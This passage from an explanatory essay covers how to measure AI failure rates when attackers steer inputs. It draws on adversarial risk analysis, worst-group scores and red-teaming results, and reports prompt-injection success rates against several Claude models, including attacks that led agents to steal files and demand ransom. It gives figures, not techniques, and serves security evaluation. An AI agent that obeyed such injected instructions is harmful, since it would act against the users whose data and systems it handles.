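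Brown and Cox answered that analysts can't account for facts that only the attacker knows, and that one counterexample refutes a general claim. Both points are correct, but a counterexample shows that the formula can mislead, not how often it does. The objection about scale also has some merit. Modeling the attacker requires assumptions about goals, resources and knowledge, which may be as hard to estimate as the probability of an attack.

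The National Research Council took a position between the two in its 2008 review of the government's bioterrorism risk assessment. It objected to relying only on experts' guesses about what terrorists will do, and said the analysis should produce the probability of each choice instead of taking it as an input. But it kept probability theory and recommended using models of intelligent attackers alongside the existing event trees.

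A weakness of standard game theory models is that they assume each side knows a lot about the other. *An Adversarial-Risk-Analysis Approach to Counterterrorist Online Surveillance* describes a hybrid method, adversarial risk analysis, that drops this assumption of common knowledge. The defender can assign probabilities to what an attacker might want and know, then work out the attacker's best choice in each case. Using q for the chance that a hostile user finds group B is a very simple version of this.

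### Attackers outside the evaluator's list

If a defender can't estimate the attacker's probabilities at all, Brown and Cox recommend the defence with the smallest worst-case expected loss across all the probabilities that fit the known facts. *Optimizing Department of Homeland Security* applies the same minimax principle to defence spending and assumes that attackers will see the investments and react.

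Group DRO has the same mathematical form, with an imaginary opponent who chooses the mix of groups. As s approaches 1, the steered-share formula approaches the worst group's failure rate. A worst-group score can therefore be read as the failure rate when every request is hostile, but only if attackers must choose from the evaluator's list of groups.

Users may choose inputs from a group the evaluator has not listed. Suppose a third group, C, makes up one in ten million ordinary inputs, and the system fails on all of them. C adds 0.00001 percentage points to the average failure rate, and an evaluator who lists only A and B will report a worst-group failure rate of 20%. If people who have found C use it in 1% of all requests, the overall failure rate is 1.03%, more than four times the rate the formula gives for B. Random testing is very unlikely to reveal C, and the cap of p/w does not limit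 its failure rate.

In CAISI's test, the strongest attack already in the test suite succeeded 11% of the time against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for that model on some of the tasks and tried them on others. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The model is old, but for newer models too, the success rate of the best known attack is only a lower limit on what a new attack might achieve.

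Fixing the worst listed group may also help less than expected, because attackers can switch to another group. Suppose a developer eliminates B's failures, but another group, too rare to affect the average, has a failure rate of 15%. With s at 1%, the overall failure rate falls only from 0.23% to 0.16%, whereas without steering the same fix would remove two thirds of all failures.

Attackers can also choose among settings and goals. VentureBeat reports that none of 200 attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in a coding environment, although the model often failed with a graphical interface. For Claude Opus 4.8, VentureBeat reports that attack success rates varied about tenfold across four settings. CAISI's 57% was an average over five malicious tasks, and attacks succeeded much more often on some than on others. The tasks ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding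 a ransom, so the average is a poor guide to the harm an attacker could do.

### Measuring the effort an attack takes

Taking the maximum failure rate over every possible input would remove the dependence on a list, but it would be uninformative for most systems because at least one input probably fails every time. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a public competition in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts against 13 leading models, and every model failed at least once. That is about 19,000 attempts per model, enough to produce several failures even at a rate of 0.03%.

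The models did differ sharply in how many successful attacks people found, so it is more useful to measure how much effort a successful attack takes, for example by the success rate after a given number of attempts. In the competition, attacks that worked on the more robust models often worked on the less robust ones too, but the reverse was less likely.

By this measure, some systems have improved considerably. On a test by the security firm Gray Swan, attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeeded 2.0% of the time within 15 attempts, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*. Schneier reports a rate of 16.5% for the most robust model from another company in that July 2026 comparison. In Anthropic's browser tests, safeguards outside the model cut the success rate against Opus 4.5 from 8.0% to 1.4%.

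Opus 5 also had no failures in 129 browser scenarios. If those were a random sample, the rule of three would put the failure rate below about 2.3%. But that estimate doesn't cover attacks that nobody has invented yet, and these figures come from the model's developer. Schneier thinks prompt injection is impossible to prevent in general, but agrees that defences against specific kinds are getting much better.

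Red-team tests estimate r, the success rate of someone who is trying. They can't estimate s, because every request in them is hostile. Counts of the misuse that a company detects give only a lower limit on s, since they omit whatever it missed. A developer who doesn't know s can still calculate how large it may become before the overall failure rate exceeds a chosen limit:

s = (limit − p)/(r − p)

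In the two-group example, the overall failure rate stays below 0.1% only if steered requests make up less than about 0.35% of the total. If people find group C, where every input fails, that limit drops to 0.07%.
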